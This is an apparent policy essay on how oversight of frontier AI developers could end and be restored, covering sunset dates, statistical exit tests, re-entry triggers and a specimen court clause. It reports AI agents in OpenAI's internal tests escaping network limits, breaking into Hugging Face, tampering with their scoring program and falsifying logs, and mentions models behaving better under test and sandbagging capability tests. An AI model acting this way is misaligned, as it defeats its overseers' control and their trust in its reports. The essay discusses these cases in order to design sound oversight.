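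Legislators can also end a law for every company at once, regardless of each one's record, much as the Supreme Court ended advance approval of voting changes in 2013. For a statute, the closest equivalent to an exit condition is a sunset date or a compulsory review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three federal proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to follow those in California, New York and Illinois if Congress let a federal law lapse.

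Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic's two models were off the market for under three weeks, so by the time a regulator starts work in 2028, the models its founders had in mind could easily be obsolete. None of the three proposals is law yet, so Congress still has time to decide how each would end.

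## How exit conditions for AI oversight could be written

Proposals for supervising AI companies go into far more detail about starting oversight than about ending it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements for stopping an AI system, and none gave a complete account of when a stopped system may start again. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a similar gap in a framework that OpenAI proposed to policymakers. The framework was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who should assess it, three details that an exit test needs.

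### A date or a condition

Aviation regulators lift a grounding once a condition is met. When the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, its order set no return date, and each aircraft could fly again only after its operator had completed a list of corrections. The 787 returned in the same way in 2013, after operators modified its batteries. Perez points out that neither return had to wait for the accident investigation to end. The regulator wanted proof that the danger was gone, and such proof can come before the danger is fully explained.

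A halt that had an end date but no exit condition did worse. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because it treated every rig as being as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a similar one. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs.

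The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 ended more like the aircraft groundings than one would expect from the government's silence, because it ended after a specific fix that could be tested. By Perez's account, officials had pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block that method. But the directive itself remains unpublished.

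*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit is a rule based on dates, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

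Critics say these waits are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits in a forecasting model of AI progress. In those forecasts, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly behind. These estimates depend on the accuracy of the forecasting model. A fixed wait can also end before anyone has finished checking.

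*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a condition instead of a fixed wait. Each laboratory would publish in advance what reviewers must complete before the next step can begin, such as named tests and reviews of serious incidents. It would also publish how long each model took to build and to check. The paper calls unfinished checking "review debt". A fixed wait is easier to verify, because people can't dispute what counts as 14 days. It would therefore make sense to require both a minimum wait and completion of the listed work before the next step begins.

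One weakness of exit conditions is that an overseer may never decide whether the company has met them. A deadline can require the overseer to decide without requiring it to release the company. If the overseer misses the deadline, routine reporting could lapse while restrictions on dangerous activities continue. A Westminster Foundation for Democracy publication on emergency laws also treats proper reviews as central to whether sunset clauses work. The evidence on temporary laws is thin, and Bar-Siman-Tov, who carried out a large study of them, describes a lack of research on how legislatures use them.

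### Outcomes or paperwork

Pittsburgh's inspectors checked posters and signed forms, and the police used more force a few years later. An exit test should therefore measure results where it can, but only those an outsider can observe. The FTC's deletion orders show how hard this is with AI. The photo app Everalbum had trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent, and in 2021 the agency ordered it to delete the model and the underlying face data. A later order against Rite Aid required similar deletion and banned the company from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

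Both orders rely on the company's sworn statement that it has deleted everything. Perez explains that an outsider can't easily confirm this, because anyone with access can copy a model quickly, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. The ban on use is easier to enforce, since an inspector can visit a shop. When an overseer can't see from outside whether a condition has been met, it needs either continuing access or a substitute condition that it can see.

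A company can also meet the wording of a condition while defeating its purpose. A court ordered Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and added a warning screen that discouraged people from continuing. The judge held Apple in contempt in 2025, and an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. Apple would have passed an exit test that counted links, but might have failed one that counted purchases.

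Rosenbacke and colleagues want every answer from a laboratory to include a named decision-maker, a date, a number, and a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. One number they suggest is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A company could stage a few harmless reversals to raise this number, so the overseer would also need the original records. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

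With AI, even the original records may be unreliable. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tampered with the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Managers are usually the ones who stage compliance before an exit test, but these agents did something similar without anyone telling them to. Exit decisions should rely on logs from a separate system that the AI cannot alter.

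### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose an exit condition requires no serious failures in 300 tests. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the upper limit on p:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

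A model that fails almost 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If it handles 100,000 requests a day of the kind tested, it would fail almost 1,000 times a day on average. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 per cent to 1 in 10,000, at the same 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

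The independence of the tests matters as much as their number. If the 300 tests are rewordings of 30 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would put the limit near 10 per cent. The tests also have to resemble real use, and their results are weak evidence if the model detects a test and behaves better during it.

### Seven successors in one term

These figures apply to one model, but AI developers keep replacing their models. If a company released a new model every four months, the one tested in the first month would be seven releases behind by the end of a 30-month term, which is about the length of the average corporate monitorship.

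The old results would still provide some evidence if the new models shared the same safeguards, data and staff. But if each release has a 10 per cent chance of making the failure rate materially worse, the chance that none of the seven does so is 0.9^7, or 48 per cent. Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same difficulty, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites work on replacing a system with a "thought-to-be-better" one. Retesting is relatively easy for an AI developer, who can rerun 300 automated tests much faster than a police monitor can collect 300 new incidents.

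An overseer could instead judge the company's process, using its past releases to predict the next one. The same arithmetic applies to releases. After seven good ones in a row, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of bad releases is about 35 per cent. Getting that limit below 5 per cent would take 59 good releases in a row, or nearly 20 years at three a year.

An evaluator inside the company would know more than this, because they could see how it builds and checks its models. Even so, a track record over any reasonable term can't show on its own that the next model will be safe. Supervision of the company can end, but some check has to follow each important new model.

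### How long compliance must last

The case for short terms is stronger for AI than for most industries. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If an order delayed each of a company's three annual releases by six weeks, the company would lose 18 weeks a year to competitors that might be no safer. Large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of oversight most easily, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, so a long order could also protect the biggest companies from smaller ones. The fall in patents after corporate monitorships, though imprecisely measured, suggests a similar drawback.

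Duties also go out of date. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has defended temporary rules in several works for this reason. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), she argues that some temporary uncertainty helps the law keep up with society and so gives people more certainty in the long run. In *Innovation experimentalism in the age of the sharing economy*, she rejects the idea that the state should keep out of innovation, and asks when and how it should step in.

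These are good reasons to keep expensive duties short, but weaker reasons to end every duty on the same day, because giving notice of a new model costs very little. Most of the FTC's recent actions over broken consumer protection orders came within five years of the order, which supports concentrating supervision early. The voting-rights bailout rule required ten clean years, but ten years of AI development would cover about 30 models, assuming a new one every four months.

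An AI developer's oversight term should probably be measured in both months and releases. Otherwise, a company could pass by putting off difficult releases until the term ended, if only months counted, or by putting out four minor updates in a few weeks, if only releases did. Requiring two years and at least four significant models would avoid both problems, though nobody has evidence that these are the best numbers.

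Overseers could collect that evidence as they go. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, recommends borrowing methods from field experiments to make temporary rules more transparent and objective. Before ending a duty, an overseer could write down what should happen when it ends, then measure this before and after. There are too few frontier developers to compare companies well, but an overseer could end one duty at a time and track the result the duty was meant to protect.

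### Ending in stages

The main options are to end all of an AI developer's duties at once or to end them one by one, much as California's prison receiver returns prisons to the state one at a time. These duties vary a lot in cost and in how easily an overseer could restore them.

Overseers should first drop the requirements that are burdensome and easy to restore. Approval before each release is a good candidate, because it delays products and overseers could restore it with a single letter. Resident evaluators are expensive, but new ones might need months to learn how the company works, so it would be better to keep one or two with working access for a while after the rest leave. The requirement to give notice of new models should end last, because it takes little effort to meet and all the other measures depend on it.

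Staged exits can drag on, as the California receivership has. A decision date for each stage would limit the delay. A company may also neglect areas that have been released from oversight. Occasional unannounced checks of those areas would help, provided the order allows them.

A company can restore an earlier version of its software, an option that police departments don't have. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on AI in city planning, Mushkani (2026) recommends that public contracts let a city pause a system or roll it back. The contracts would also fix the price of updates, audits and retraining in advance, and set conditions for retiring the system and its data. Agreeing on prices early seems especially useful, because a buyer that can't afford an audit won't ask for one. A rollback only works if the old model is still secure and customers haven't come to depend on the new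 one.

### What outsiders can see after release

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls for developers to test their most capable models, engage external evaluators, and keep disclosing risks and incidents. According to The Decoder, the proposal includes a risk report at least every six months and reports of serious security incidents within 15 days. Because these duties would apply to every large developer, they would continue after an individual order ended, and some information would stay public after the evaluators left.

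The figures can show whether changes persist only if they use the same definitions before and after release from oversight. An exit order could list five or six measures, define them and require the company to keep publishing them for some years. Outside researchers should be able to run some of the tests themselves, as they could with Meta's housing advertisements.

Publishing a full account of a failed test can help attackers as well as researchers, because it may describe a weakness that still exists in other models. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest disclosing that a record exists, who made the decision and what happened, while the supervisor keeps the evidence. Anyone who withholds more than that would have to give a reason and a time limit. This is a fair compromise for security details, but a company should not be able to use it to hide its failure rate.

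Someone also has to interpret the data. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July, even though the company had full access to its own systems.

### Re-entry triggers

Mushkani recommends reviewing city AI systems on a schedule and whenever a signal appears, such as a cluster of complaints or a change in the data. A material change to the model or its purpose would require new authorisation. For a frontier developer, the likely signals are a model's capability, the computing power used to train it, where it operates, and what goes wrong.

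| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model passes a set score on finding software flaws | Follows the danger most closely | Tests go out of date, and a model may underperform on them |
| Compute | A training run exceeds a set number of operations | Gives warning before training starts | Misses models that do more with less |
| Deployment | Agents first get permission to act outside a closed test environment | Easy to define, and relevant to real harm | Can miss internal use and accidental escape |
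| Incident | A model breaks into another company's systems | Based on something that happened | Comes after the harm, and may discourage reporting |

Rosenbacke and colleagues include the first three in their list of actions a supervisor should be able to stop. Compute is the easiest trigger to measure early, but it goes out of date the fastest. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a developer will need only 18 per cent as much after 30 months, so a dangerous model could stay far below the old threshold. A capability trigger is less prone to this problem, but somebody has to keep writing new tests.

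A deployment trigger that covered only public products would not have applied to OpenAI's incident, because the agents were in internal tests. An incident trigger would have applied, but only after the break-in. Incident triggers also give a company a reason to classify failures as minor. To counter this, an order could treat not reporting an incident as a more serious trigger than the incident itself.

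Several triggers together will produce false alarms. If each of the four independently has a 10 per cent chance of going off needlessly in a year, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will. It would be unfair to put a company back under full supervision every time one goes off. A trigger should first lead to a short inspection, and anything longer should require a finding that something is wrong.

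A trigger is also of little use if nobody can stop the system. Perez used two language models to classify reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents left after screening. For physical harm and for AI agents, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system, while for other harms they mostly lacked the legal authority. An exit test should therefore include a shutdown drill and a rule about who may order a shutdown.

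### Who decides

The Rytr and X Corp. cases show what can happen when a regulator can cancel its own order after a change of leadership. The politics may soon change again, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

A court-enforced order offers some protection, but as in the old school cases, there may be nobody to oppose release from it if the government and the company both want it. Adding a state attorney general as a party would help. Amodei wants any federal AI law to mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas, so states could still provide oversight if the federal government lost interest.

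A new government should be able to repeal a general rule for everyone, since voters may have elected it to change policy. But releasing a single company from oversight should require published findings about that company's conduct. This requirement wouldn't stop a determined government, but it would make a politically motivated release easier to recognise and challenge.

The supervised company's influence over its supervisors also needs limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ the supervisors. The person with the power to stop a model would not report to the laboratory's chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss that person. Anthropic's framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that a developer can't choose the most lenient one.

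An independent supervisor may still fail to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss bank regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act. They also admit that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a laboratory facing a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move abroad. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business, but the researchers expect this to bind only willing companies and believe the rest would need a law.

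Release from oversight should not protect a company in a later lawsuit either, because an exit finding shows only that the company passed certain tests on a certain date. Amodei similarly argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield developers from liability for carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this argument in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### A specimen exit clause

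The following text illustrates exit conditions for an imagined developer under a court order. It does not come from a real order, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. The Developer may apply for release after 24 months, once it has put at least four covered models into use. A covered model is any AI system that can carry out long computer tasks with little human help, including the models in Schedule 1 and any that the Developer uses only internally. A material change to a model's training, tools or permissions makes it a new model.
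2. The court will grant release if the independent assessor finds that:
   - each of the last three covered models had no serious failure in 300 independent tests that the Developer had not seen, or in one retest with 300 new tests after a correction
   - the Developer shut down a running model within one hour in an unannounced drill
   - the Developer has explained every serious incident and corrected its cause.
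3. The court will decide within 90 days and publish its reasons. If it misses that date, routine reports end and all other duties continue until it decides.
4. On release, the resident evaluators leave and the Developer no longer needs approval for new models. For another 24 months, it must give the assessor 30 days' notice and test access before it puts a covered model into use. The assessor will publish the results, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
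5. The evaluators return for 90 days if a covered model reaches a capability level in Schedule 2, first gains permission to act outside a closed test environment, has a serious failure, or enters use without notice. The court may extend their stay once, by up to 12 months, if the assessor finds an uncorrected fault.
6. All duties end 24 months after release, or when any return under paragraph 5 ends, if that is later.
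7. A fund outside the Developer's control will pay the assessor. The federal regulator and the state attorney general may each enforce this order, which also binds anyone who acquires the Developer's models.

With the retest in paragraph 2, a developer whose models seriously fail in 0.1 per cent of cases would have an 81 per cent chance of passing all three rounds, even if the corrections achieved nothing. Without the retest, the chance would be 41 per cent. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of passing all three rounds with the retest would still be under 0.1 per cent. The retest therefore avoids the problem in the Oakland example, where a strict test could keep a fairly good department under oversight for years.

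Suppose the court releases the developer in month 27, and the developer wants to launch a new model in month 33. Under this clause, the assessor hears about the model by month 32 and runs 300 new tests. If the model passes and has no major new abilities, it launches on time, and the developer loses little because it can do its own final checks during the same 30 days. If the order had ended on a set date instead, nobody outside the company would have a right to examine the model.

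If the model turns out to be far better at breaking into computers and crosses a level in Schedule 2, the evaluators return. But nothing in paragraph 5 stops the company from launching on day 31, when they may have barely started. The clause also needs to keep the model out of use until the evaluators finish a list of checks fixed in advance or 90 days pass, whichever comes first. The 90-day limit matches the top of the range Amodei proposed for internal research use, and it prevents an evaluator who never finishes from blocking the model indefinitely.

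A danger that nobody listed would be harder to catch. Schedule 2 would be nearly three years old by then, so the court should review it every year. The assessor can also choose new tests for each model, which is probably the better protection. But a model that escapes during the company's own testing, as OpenAI's agents did, might do harm before the notice period began. The clause would bring the evaluators back afterwards only if someone at the company noticed the escape and reported it.

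On the four-month assumption, the developer would deploy about six models before the last duties ended. It would release the seventh to the public without notifying the assessor, and only the general law would apply to that model.
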